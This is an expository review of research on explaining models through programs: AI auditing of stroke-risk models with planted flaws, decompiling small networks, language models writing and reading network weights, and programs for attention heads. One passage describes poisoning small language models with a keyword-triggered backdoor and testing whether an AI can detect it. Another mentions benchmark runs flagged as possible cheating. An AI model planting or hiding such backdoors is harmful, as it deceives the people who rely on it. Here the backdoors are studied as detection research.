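- **An underrated group.** The model subtracts 1 from the log-odds of patients with certain features, such as women who have lost half their field of vision.
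- **A reversed risk factor.** Drowsiness, for example, lowers the predicted risk instead of raising it.
- **An implausible step.** The log-odds suddenly change by 1 at some cutoff, such as the age of 69.

GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. Its only tool ran code that could send data on invented patients to the audited model and receive the predictions. Liu and Yang didn't tell it that anyone had planted flaws, and they set the rules for judging its reports beforehand. An audit typically took 16 minutes and 12 calls to the tool.

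Astra had to write its surrogate in this form:

log-odds = *a* + Σ *bᵢxᵢ* + Σ *cⱼ* max(*xⱼ* − *kⱼ*, 0) + Σ *dᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ*.

The terms with *b* add a fixed amount per unit, for instance per year of age. The terms with *c* apply only above a cutoff *k*, for instance to each year of age after 70. The products let two facts have a joint effect. Astra could choose the terms and the numbers, but it couldn't use loops, conditions or any other operation.

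The restriction matters for some of the flaws. One of them lowers the risk only for patients who have a particular severe stroke syndrome, trouble with language and a loss of vision on one side. In Python, that takes a single line:

```python
if severe_syndrome and language_trouble and vision_loss:
    log_odds -= 1
```

A formula with products of only two facts can approximate this but not express it exactly. This restriction lets software evaluate every surrogate in the same way, and a reader knows what each term means. Astra reported the flaws in a separate list, where it could name groups with several features.

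Liu and Yang compared Astra's surrogates with an analyst's surrogate, a 42-term formula that they fitted to each model's predictions. The table shows the average *R*² on patients from a later period of the trial.

| Audited model | Astra's surrogate | Analyst's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 |
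| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 |

Astra's formulas matched the models more closely but were much longer, with a median of 128 terms. An analyst who allowed 128 terms might well have matched the models as closely. Liu and Yang admit that such a formula can be tested but is too long for a clinician to understand at a glance.

A surrogate can have a high *R*² and still miss the important flaw. The analyst's formula had no joint term for any of the eight groups that Liu and Yang planted, yet its *R*² was above 0.9 for every model. Each planted flaw affected only 6% to 13% of patients, so a formula could omit it and still predict most of the variation.

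### Finding flaws and reporting too many

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures were on the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder (trouble judging where things are), the weakest of the factors they reversed. Since the three audits of each model always had the same outcome, the result is better counted as success on 23 of 24 models.

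A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but this doesn't make it a better auditor in general. They knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, whereas Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of those factors. Astra's instructions also asked for exactly these three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how well Astra would find an unexpected kind.

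Astra also reported many other problems. Software could check 1,089 of its reports. To pass, a reported step or group had to change the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail, but 655 (60%) did.

| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Present in the model, but below the threshold | 412 |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
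| Not found in the model | 164 |

Most of the failures were real effects that were too small to meet the threshold. Of the 412 effects below it, 409 were steps in the gradient-boosted trees and the explainable boosting machines. Both kinds of model make predictions by adding up many small jumps, so an auditor that lists every jump will produce a long and mostly correct list. The median jump was 0.15, which would raise a risk of 20% to about 22.5%, a change few doctors would want to correct.

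Liu and Yang devised these categories after seeing the results. The category for small effects has no lower limit, and one in eight of its steps was below 0.05. For 164 of the reports it checked (15%), software couldn't find what they described. These are more worrying because they may describe something that happens only to an unusual patient Astra invented, or nothing at all.

When Astra found the planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. This would help a user who knew that the model had a serious flaw, but Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, and software couldn't find the top problem in 11 of them. This is easy to remedy, since a program can query the model to check every report before a person reads it.

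A correct report about a model may still be wrong about patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships it had found in the clean models, such as a factor that seemed to raise the risk when it shouldn't. Only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of factors. The models had learned a good deal of noise, so even an accurate report about them would include it.

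Seeing the weights made little difference. For the two clean neural networks, Astra's surrogates averaged an *R*² of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. In their earlier *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang planted relationships in simulated networks of up to 38,401 weights. With a tool for running calculations, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 attempts, and queries alone worked as well as access to the weights. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and their inputs are short lists of facts, which can be covered more thoroughly than anyone could cover the possible inputs of a language model.

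### Reconstructing single mistakes

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) explains individual wrong answers, rather than a model's general behaviour, on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of the coloured-grid puzzles. Its method, behaviour-conditioned symbolic synthesis, assumes that many mistakes come from a rule close to the right one.

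The method starts from a reference program that solves the puzzle. A language model sees this program and the wrong answer, then changes a few lines to try to produce that answer. Software runs the changed program and keeps it only if its output matches the wrong answer, though up to two cells may differ in larger grids. The language model gets 15 attempts at each wrong answer.

In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent mistake corresponds to this change, shown in simplified form:

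```python
red_shape = least_common(shapes)   # reference program
red_shape = rightmost(shapes)      # changed program
```

The changed rule works for two of the puzzle's three examples and fails on the last. This suggests that people noticed a simple pattern and didn't check it against everything they had seen.

The method reproduced 49.1% of the 7,402 human mistakes. For comparison, LeGris and colleagues tried more than 16 million single-line changes. These reproduced 25.8% of the mistakes on the puzzles they tested, about half as many as their method did. The table shows the results for people and two language models on these puzzles. Reasoning effort determines how much GPT-OSS-120B writes before it answers.

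| Solver | Puzzles solved | Mistakes reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% |

The programs for mistakes were usually shorter than the correct programs. Some of this comes from the method, which can replace or remove lines but not add them, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers as a baseline. On puzzles that both people and models got wrong, the programs for GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes were 29.3% shorter than this baseline at low reasoning effort and 18.6% shorter at high effort. The model's mistakes seem to follow simpler rules when it reasons less.

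The human mistakes that the method reproduced had a median of two matching programs, so a match doesn't show which rule the person followed. LeGris and colleagues confirmed this with mistakes they had created from known programs. With up to three changes allowed, the method found a matching program for 99.3% of these mistakes but recovered the original program only about two-thirds of the time.

These programs have no agreement rate, because each one fits a single answer. Matching a whole grid is harder than matching a yes or no, but it is still only one test. It is easier to test a language model again than to bring back people who took part in a past experiment. An analyst could give the model the same puzzle with a new test grid, in which the rightmost shape isn't the one the model coloured red before, and see whether the changed program predicts its answer.

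### Watching instead of asking

Sometimes an analyst can't choose the inputs at all and can only observe what somebody does. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, wrote programs to predict the actions of people and AI agents from short recordings. Their method, ROTE, has a language model write up to 30 Python programs that might explain a recording, and then gives each program a weight:

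*p*(program | recording) ∝ *p*(program) × Π *p*(action | situation, program).

Each program predicts one action at each step. If the prediction matches the observed action, the program's weight is multiplied by 1 − ε, where ε is a small probability of error. Otherwise, its weight is multiplied by ε/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of possible actions. With six actions and an ε of 0.1, for example, a wrong prediction makes a program 45 times less plausible relative to one that was right, but doesn't eliminate it. Keeping such programs is useful because people and language models don't always act consistently. The final prediction combines the predictions of the most plausible programs.

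Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a small grid world with walls and coloured blocks, and in a simulated home where AI agents did chores.

| Observed agent | Prediction | ROTE | Asking a language model directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in the grid | Next ten actions | 52.2% | 34.0% |
| People in the grid | Next ten actions | 32.9% | 17.6% |
| AI agents doing chores | Next tool | 53.7% | 33.3% |

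The grid world has six possible actions, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. ROTE does clearly better, but its programs still predict most of people's actions incorrectly. Jha and colleagues describe its predictions of people as human-level because 25 human predictors did about as well overall. The human predictors were better at recognising goals, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, while ROTE was better at predicting repetitive movements.

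After 20 steps in one grid, ROTE used the same programs to predict the agent's behaviour in another grid. It was less accurate there, but still more accurate than the alternatives. Once written, the programs also predict long sequences of actions much faster than a language model that writes a new answer at every step.

These experiments used small language models, and some of the programs are poor descriptions. One published example for the simulated home always predicts that the agent will use a tool called "Explore" if that tool is available. Its later rules for picking up and putting down objects apply only when "Explore" is unavailable. The program would be right whenever the agent explores, regardless of the chore.

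## Recovering a program from the weights of a small network

An analyst who has a model's weights can try to recover the model's own steps by decompiling it. The term comes from software, where a compiler translates source code into processor instructions and a decompiler tries to turn those instructions back into readable code.

A neural network is harder to decompile than a compiled program because it usually has no source code to recover. Training rewards correct outputs however the network produces them, so the trained network may not correspond to any short program. So far, researchers have decompiled whole networks only when the networks were small and either learned a simple task or followed a plan that someone had already worked out.

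### A programming language for transformers

In a transformer's attention layers, each position in a text gathers information from other positions and gives some of them more weight than others. A feed-forward layer then transforms the information at each position separately. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues designed the programming language RASP around these operations. Its `select` operation compares every pair of positions and records which pairs match. Its `aggregate` operation fetches information from the matching positions and averages it if there are several.

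This short RASP-style program marks doubled letters. The query is the position that needs information, and the key is a position that might supply it.

```python
before = select(positions, positions, lambda key, query: key == query - 1)
previous = aggregate(before, tokens)
doubled = tokens == previous
```

For the word "hello", the first line pairs each position with the one before it. The second line copies the previous letter to each position, so the second "l" receives the first "l". The third line compares each letter with the one it received, and only the second "l" matches. A transformer can carry out the first two lines with attention and the third with a feed-forward layer.

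In 2023, Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights without any training. The resulting networks do what the programs specify, so researchers use them to test whether interpretability tools find what they should. Several groups have also recovered RASP programs from Tracr's networks, but this is much easier than decompiling a trained network because each Tracr network was compiled from a program.

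### Networks designed for conversion

One way around the problem is to train only networks that can always be converted into a program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) did this in *Learning Transformer Programs* by restricting what a transformer can learn.

A Transformer Program stores each variable in its own section of the list of numbers that represents a position, whereas an ordinary transformer mixes everything it has computed about the position throughout the list. Each attention head (one of several units in a layer that gather information independently) reads a fixed set of variables and writes its result into a new section. The head must match each query value to exactly one key value and look only at the closest position with that key value.

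Training adjusts a network in small steps, which doesn't suit all-or-nothing choices. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained probabilities for the choices, gradually concentrated them on fewer choices, and kept the most likely one at the end. Software then converts the network into a Python program that computes exactly the same outputs, and people can step through it with an ordinary debugger.

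The converted code can still take some work to understand. One network learned to recall which number had followed a given letter earlier in the input. Its first attention head mostly fetches the previous token, but the Python code lists the positions one by one instead of stating a rule like `key == query - 1`. Position 2 attends to position 1, position 3 attends to position 2, and so on, except that position 9 attends to position 0. A reader has to recognise the general rule and notice the exception.

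Friedman and colleagues report that these networks performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size on tasks that included sorting and finding names in text. A Transformer Program is a decision program found through training. The conversion works only for networks trained under the restrictions, so it can't explain a model already trained in the usual way.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, left out the restrictions but used a simpler kind of network. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a short list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Their method, MIPS, works as follows:

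1. Software looks for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that leaves the outputs unchanged.
3. It groups hidden states that are nearly identical. The network is now a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state and the output for every state and input.
4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python loop.

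When a network had learned to add binary numbers, its 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four groups. Four groups can represent two bits, and these turned out to be the digit to write down and the digit to carry. With clearer names, the recovered program is:

```python
def add(first, second):              # lowest digits come first
    carry, result = 0, []
    for x, y in zip(first, second):
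        result.append(carry ^ x ^ y)   # 1 if an odd number of them are 1
        carry = carry + x + y > 1
    return result
```

The program adds binary numbers using the method children learn for adding on paper. Michaud and colleagues proved that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones they had never tested.

Simplifying the weights can make the recovered program readable. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in its input, MIPS without this step produced five interlocking equations with constants such as 198 and 483, from which few people could guess the task. After the weights were simplified, MIPS produced a program that behaves the same way but simply stores the last five numbers and adds them.

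MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, solved 30, and failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The comparison is weak evidence about today's language models, because GPT-4 Turbo is old and received only two ten-item lists per task. Michaud and colleagues also left out any task that their networks failed to learn.

In some of the 30 failures, the network's states were slightly noisy, so the table contained a few wrong entries and no simple formula fitted it. In others, the network stored a continuous quantity instead of moving between separate states, for example when working out whether 0 or 1 was the more common digit so far. These networks solved their tasks perfectly, but they had no finite table to extract.

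### Rewriting an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start with small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They translate the entire network into a RASP program, which is usually enormous, and then remove everything that makes little difference to the outputs.

The translation relies on some simple algebra. In the first layer, the network represents position *i* as

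*xᵢ* = *E tᵢ* + *P pᵢ*,

where *tᵢ* is a list with a 1 for the token at that position and 0s elsewhere, *pᵢ* marks the position itself in the same way, and *E* and *P* are weights. An attention head scores how much position *i* should take from position *s* by calculating *xᵢ*ᵀ*W xₛ*, where *W* also comes from the weights. Multiplying this out gives

*tᵢ*ᵀ(*E*ᵀ*WE*)*tₛ* + *tᵢ*ᵀ(*E*ᵀ*WP*)*pₛ* + *pᵢ*ᵀ(*P*ᵀ*WE*)*tₛ* + *pᵢ*ᵀ(*P*ᵀ*WP*)*pₛ*.

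The total is the same as before, but each product in brackets is now a table a person can read. *E*ᵀ*WE* has a row and a column for every token and shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. *P*ᵀ*WP* does the same for positions. If its large numbers all lie just beside the diagonal, the head attends to the previous position, like the first line of the program for doubled letters.

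The same algebra works in later layers, but each layer takes the output of every earlier layer as input, so the number of combinations grows very quickly. Huang and colleagues trained two networks to find the most frequent character in a string. The single-layer network became a program of 56 lines, while the four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines.

Layer normalisation is one part of a transformer that doesn't split into separate terms, because it rescales the numbers at each position by their own spread. Huang and colleagues replace it with a fixed scaling, which is acceptable only if the network's outputs hardly change.

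To shorten the program, software attaches an adjustable gate to each connection and trains the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the program's predictions close to the network's. This is a causal test because it measures the effect of removing a part. The software unfolds and prunes the program in stages, so it never handles all 16 million lines at once. Finally, it tries to replace the remaining tables with named operations from a library, such as "key equals query".

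Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to the same three lines. They calculate each character's share of the string, use the shares as scores, and predict the character with the highest score.

Another network had learned to copy a list in which no token repeats. Its program first records, at every position, which token came just before. To continue the copy after a 7, it finds an earlier token that came just after a 7 and outputs that token. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head and had already found it in language models by other methods.

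The program for brackets is less obvious. Its network takes a string of opening and closing brackets, nested at most four deep, and outputs which symbols may come next. The program calculates what share of the input so far each symbol makes up, including a marker that appears once at the start. A person would probably keep a count instead, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. After the marker and "(()", opening brackets make up two quarters of the input, and closing brackets and the marker make up one quarter each. The surplus of opening over closing brackets equals the marker's share, so the depth is 1. The program allows another opening bracket while the surplus is less than four times the marker's share, a closing bracket when there is any surplus, and the end of the string when there is none.

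Queries alone could not distinguish this method from a running count, but the weights can.

### Which transformers have a short program

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. Some networks still worked on the longer inputs and some didn't. The table shows how many tasks in each group yielded a short program. A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as balanced brackets.

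| Kind of task | Network works on longer inputs | Network fails on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

This fits an older conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. A network that has learned a general procedure can apply it at any length, and there is a short program to extract, unlike in a network that has only learned tricks for the input lengths in its training data.

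This contrast may be slightly overstated, however, because Huang and colleagues also compared program and network on inputs of up to 150 tokens. If a network breaks down on long inputs, the program would have to reproduce all of the network's mistakes there. Some of the failed networks might still have a short program that describes them well up to 50 tokens.

A decompilation counted as successful if the program made the same predictions as the network, at every position that mattered, on at least 90% of inputs. Although that agreement rate is not especially high, these programs are better evidence about the mechanism than a surrogate with the same score, because every line comes from particular connections in the network. The pruning shows that those connections are enough to reproduce most of the outputs. The connections it removed may still matter on the other inputs, and some of the program's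 numbers were adjusted to fit the network's predictions.

A short program can also contain an untranslated part. In the program for sorting a list, one line calls a small neural network that no operation from the library could replace. Huang and colleagues examined the network on twelve inputs and concluded that it picks out the largest entry, or signals the end of the list if no entry stands out. That interpretation is plausible, but the program still runs the network itself.

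Huang and colleagues doubt that an entire language model could have a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied. They think it more likely that some parts of a language model have simple RASP programs of their own.

### Networks that a language model writes

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra can read and write the weights of small networks directly. The paper calls this weight-space programming. In the experiments on writing game-playing networks, Astra received a game's description and source code and produced all the weights of a working network in one reply, without training it or running any code.

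The games came from MinAtar, a miniature version of Atari played on a 10×10 grid. In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and break bricks. Maier (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra's network averaged 517.4 points in this game, compared with 25.3 for a network that Takehi and colleagues trained for 500 million steps with PPO. Astra's networks did slightly worse than PPO in *Asterix* (53.2 against 55.2) and much worse in *Seaquest* (53.1 against 88.9).

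Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated the work in three days and obtained Breakout scores of 514, 550 and 307 (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). They also made two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down, to check that Astra was not recalling a network from its training data. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on these, but the new networks it wrote for them averaged 515. The result is therefore real, although the comparison with PPO makes Astra look better than it should. Goworek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which well-tuned PPO scored about 679 in the same game, though that study may have counted the score differently.

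Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, working separately, each decompiled Astra's Breakout network into Python. They had the network's weights and design, and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with Python, but their instructions forbade them to run any part of the network on an input or to simulate the game. Nothing enforced this, but another agent checked afterwards and found that both had complied.

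Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tried, which is very strong evidence about behaviour even though it isn't a proof. Over 1,000 games, the programs and the network all averaged exactly 502.9 points. In outline, they follow this plan:

```python
def move(ball, paddle):
    landing = predict_landing_column(ball)   # allows for bounces
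    if landing < paddle:
        return "left"
    if landing > paddle:
        return "right"
    return "stay"
```

The agents also agreed on where the network does this. Two units in the first layer track which way the ball is moving, four others predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Nothing in the network depends on the bricks, which it breaks only because it keeps returning the ball.

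In another test, the agents didn't know that the network played a game. They still worked out that its inputs form a 10×10 grid and wrote programs that reproduced its outputs in every board situation.

### Why the Breakout network was easy to translate

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's network are nonzero. A zero weight means no connection, so about 96% of the network is effectively missing. Only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything.

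The remaining weights are also unusually large. Those leading into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000. Multiplying by such large numbers magnifies small differences so much that a unit is either fully on or fully off and behaves like an `if` statement. In a network trained with PPO, Goworek and colleagues found that nearly all the weights were in use, with a median size of 0.08 and none as large as 9. Units in such a network can be partly on, and nobody decided beforehand what each one should do.

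Astra's reply described the network's design, and the agents' reading of the weights matched that description. The agents were recovering a plan that Astra had already made and compiled into switches, much as other researchers have recovered programs from Tracr's networks.

Decompilation worked regardless of how well a network played. The two agents also decompiled networks written by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged only 14 points and 1 point respectively, and reproduced their bad play in every state tested. GPT-5.6 Sol was able to decompile Astra's Breakout network even though it could not write a strong one itself.

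Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, found the same style of network in a larger experiment. Language models received the source code of 20 unpublished puzzle games and had to produce players for levels they hadn't seen. Depending on the test, they set the weights of a given network, designed a network and set its weights, or wrote a Python program. The table shows the range for the four strongest models, which could revise their work after feedback.

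| What the model wrote | Success on new levels |
|---|---|
| Weights for a given network | 33–56% |
| Its own network, with weights | 68–90% |
| A Python program | 97–100% |

In the networks that the models designed, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls these networks "programs in network form". The rules of the experiment encouraged this style by forbidding the models to fit weights to data, but they don't explain why plain Python did so much better. When Lehmann kept the best model's designs but trained the weights from scratch, the networks succeeded only 1% of the time.

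Programs also outscored networks in work at the Alan Turing Institute. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, while its networks scored about 31. If people need to be able to inspect a game player, it therefore makes more sense to ask a language model for a program than to have it encode a plan in a network and then use a second agent to recover the plan.

### What agents find in trained networks

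Goworek and colleagues also trained networks in the ordinary way on three games that Takehi and colleagues hadn't used, and asked Astra what each network did. This time Astra had only the weights and no Python.

One game was Whac-A-Mole, with nine holes arranged in a square. Astra named the game in all three attempts and described the holes correctly. For an earlier network that had learned to use only six of the holes, Astra identified exactly those six. But it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In this version, the player hits a mole with the action that normally does nothing, and Astra concluded that the network avoids that action.

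In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described a player that moves down past hazards towards a moving target, but it never identified the target as the source of the hazards, and it called the game *Frogger* every time. The third game is a shooter in which "up" and "down" fire at targets instead of moving the player. Astra worked this out in one of three attempts, by reasoning that those actions must do something else because the player never leaves the middle row.

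The layout is easy to recover because each weight in the first layer belongs to a known square of the grid and a labelled kind of object, such as a hazard or a reward. If nothing of that kind ever appears on a square, training leaves the weight near its small starting value. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to turn the first layers of the original game networks into heat maps, which clearly show the maze in *Pac-Man* and the paddle's row. Astra did similar arithmetic without Python, which is impressive, but a program must also specify what the player does when objects appear, and a map of their locations doesn't include that.

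The comparison with Breakout isn't quite fair, because the agents that decompiled the Breakout network could use Python. Goworek and colleagues asked only for a description of the trained networks, so an agent with better tools might still be able to turn one into a program. That program could be short if PPO found a simple strategy and spread it over thousands of small weights, or long if PPO found thousands of minor rules that together produce good play.

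Some tasks probably have no short program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, again without tools and without seeing the images.

| Method | Digits recognised |
|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| The same network, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

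Astra wrote detectors for strokes, loops and bars, and matched them against several drawings of each digit. This worked fairly well for 0 and 1 and badly for 9. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 fell back on hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning. The trained network evidently uses much that Astra's plan leaves out. If it uses thousands of slight regularities in how people write, a faithful translation would have to list them and would be about as hard to read as the weights.

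### Arithmetic without understanding

A language model may also fill gaps in its reading of the weights with what it expects to find. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 the weights of trained image classifiers as plain text. Each classifier had about 125,000 weights, and Opus 5.5 could not run code or test the classifiers.

Opus 5.5's arithmetic was often excellent. For example, it correctly inferred from one classifier's weights that training had stopped after three steps. Networks of this kind keep a running average that normally starts at 1 and retains 90% of its old value at each step, so stored values near 0.9³ = 0.729 suggest three steps.

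Opus 5.5 was much less reliable about what the numbers meant. Another classifier had learned to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten categories, four of vehicles and six of animals. Opus 5.5 noticed that the ten outputs fall into groups of four and six, and named the categories in their usual order. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs without changing the network's calculations. Opus 5.5 found the four vehicle outputs in their new places but still named them by the usual order, so it mistook cars and trucks for deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of categories, all incorrectly.

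It made a similar mistake with a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, describing the network as a classifier of animal photographs. It had correctly found a feature that responds to green and favours output 4, but it concluded that output 4 means "frog" when it actually means trees.

Running a decompiled program wouldn't expose this kind of error. A program that chooses output 4 whenever the network does has a perfect agreement rate, whether its author calls that output `trees` or `frog`. Someone has to check the names separately by looking at the inputs that produce each output.

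Ahmed ran most of these tests only once and didn't test Astra. It is also unreasonable to expect a model to trace 125,000 weights by hand in one reply, and Opus 5.5 only sampled the middle layers, according to its reply. The results show that a correct guess about a famous dataset is weak evidence that a model has followed the computation.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several language models more systematically, on 42 tasks with networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The models could analyse the weights with code, but software limited or blocked attempts to run the networks. The best possible score is 1.

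| Task | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what a network does or has learned | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Writing a network from scratch | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Repairing a fault | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Recognising that a requested edit is impossible | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.22 | 0.21 |

These scores are lower bounds, because any run that the software flagged as possible cheating scored 0 until someone reviewed it, and GPT-6.1 Sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks. The reading questions are narrower than decompilation, such as which game a network plays or which heads perform a certain function. A model can answer them without being able to write down everything the network does, so the reading scores are less encouraging for decompilation than they look. The repair scores are perhaps a better sign of how much the models understood, and their edits to language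 models mostly failed or damaged other abilities.

Goworek and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested whether Astra could detect sabotage. They trained pairs of small language models with 190 million weights each, and poisoned one of each pair so that it would write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra read the weights without running any code. It picked out the poisoned model in 10 of 10 attempts when the poison was present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it was added at the end. The second result could be luck. Astra never found the keyword or described the gibberish.

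Astra gets further with language models when it has tools. Takehi and colleagues' best-known result is a small edit that raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that Astra achieved this by writing Python programs, with a limited number of model runs, rather than by looking at raw weights. It traced the model's endless repetition to two layers and changed 0.016% of the weights. Maier notes that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability.

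In another experiment, Astra used Python to search three small language models, without running them, for attention heads that copy earlier text. According to Maier, it found exactly the right heads in all three, using a method that human researchers had already published. Huang and colleagues' program for lists also copies earlier text, but it accounted for nearly everything its network did. Astra found a few heads in models that nobody has translated as a whole.

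## Replacing attention heads in a language model with programs

Researchers can also replace one part of a language model with a program and see whether the model still works. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this with attention heads in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*.

### What an attention head computes

A head determines how much each position takes from other positions, and what it takes. For every position, the head multiplies the incoming list of numbers by three tables of weights, which gives a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the query at position *t* with the key at each position *i* by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

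*aₜᵢ* = exp(*qₜ*·*kᵢ*/√*d*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*qₜ*·*kⱼ*/√*d*),

where *d* is the length of the query. The head then averages the values using these weights:

*yₜ* = Σ*ᵢ* *aₜᵢ vᵢ*.

The attention weights for a text of *n* tokens form a table with *n* rows and *n* columns, called the attention pattern. Row *t* shows how much position *t* attends to each position. In GPT-2 and most later language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

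Hayes and colleagues wrote programs that predict the attention pattern from the text alone. The values still come from the network.

### Writing a program for each head

They worked with four models: BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. The method works as follows:

1. Software runs the model on simple stories and records each head's attention patterns.
2. It keeps the strongest 2.5% of the attention weights and lists them in a prompt as pairs of tokens.
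3. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the prompt and writes Python functions that take a sentence and return an attention pattern.
4. Software scores the functions and shows Claude where the best one did well and badly. Claude revises it once.
5. Software tests both versions on stories that Claude hasn't seen and keeps the better one.

One prompt describes a head in GPT-2's first layer. In a sentence about a girl called Lily, nearly every token puts at least 97% of its attention on itself. The final full stop puts 96.8% on itself and 2.2% on an earlier exclamation mark. A good program for this head could be very short:

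```python
def predict_attention(tokens):
    return np.eye(len(tokens))   # each token looks only at itself
```

Other programs use the language-processing libraries spaCy and NLTK to look for grammatical relations. spaCy's standard English parser is itself a trained neural network, so a program that relies on it isn't fully transparent.

The whole library cost about $150, or 9 cents per head. Claude wrote fewer than 4,000 candidate programs, and the final library has 1,664, one for each head in the four models. The abstract gives the library's size as "fewer than 1,000", which would fit the three smaller models, which have 992 heads in total.

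### How well the programs fit

Hayes and colleagues measured the overlap between the true pattern *A* and the predicted pattern *P*:

overlap = Σ min(*Aᵢⱼ*, *Pᵢⱼ*) / Σ max(*Aᵢⱼ*, *Pᵢⱼ*).

Suppose a token gives three positions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of its attention, and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0. The smaller values at each position add up to 0.7, and the larger ones to 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. The overlap is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54.

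Misplaced attention counts twice in this score, so the score is lower than the share of attention a program places correctly. The program in the example places 70% of the attention correctly but scores 54%. An overlap of 69% means a program places about 82% correctly.

The table shows average overlaps. A head's own program is the one Claude wrote from that head's patterns, and the best program is the highest-scoring one in the library.

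| Model | Heads | Own program | Best program, appendix | Best program, main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 46% | 61% | 69% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 28% | 67% | 74% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | not tested | not tested | 79% |

The last two columns seem to describe the same quantity but differ by 7 or 8 points. The 70% in the abstract is a median, and the 99% in the discussion is the average for the best-fitting heads, not for a whole model. BERT, whose heads can attend to tokens in both directions, was the hardest to fit. Many heads across the four models have an overlap below 60%.

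For 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads and 703 of TinyLlama's 704, the best program had been written for a different head. This is partly because the programs are so similar. If a hundred heads all attend to the first token, their programs will be nearly identical, and a head's own program will rarely be the best one for it.

The low scores of TinyLlama's own programs are more worrying. Claude usually failed to work out a head's rule from its examples, and a search through the library compensated for this. A program chosen this way may still describe where the head attends, but it is a general template that happens to fit and doesn't distinguish the head from others matched to the same template.

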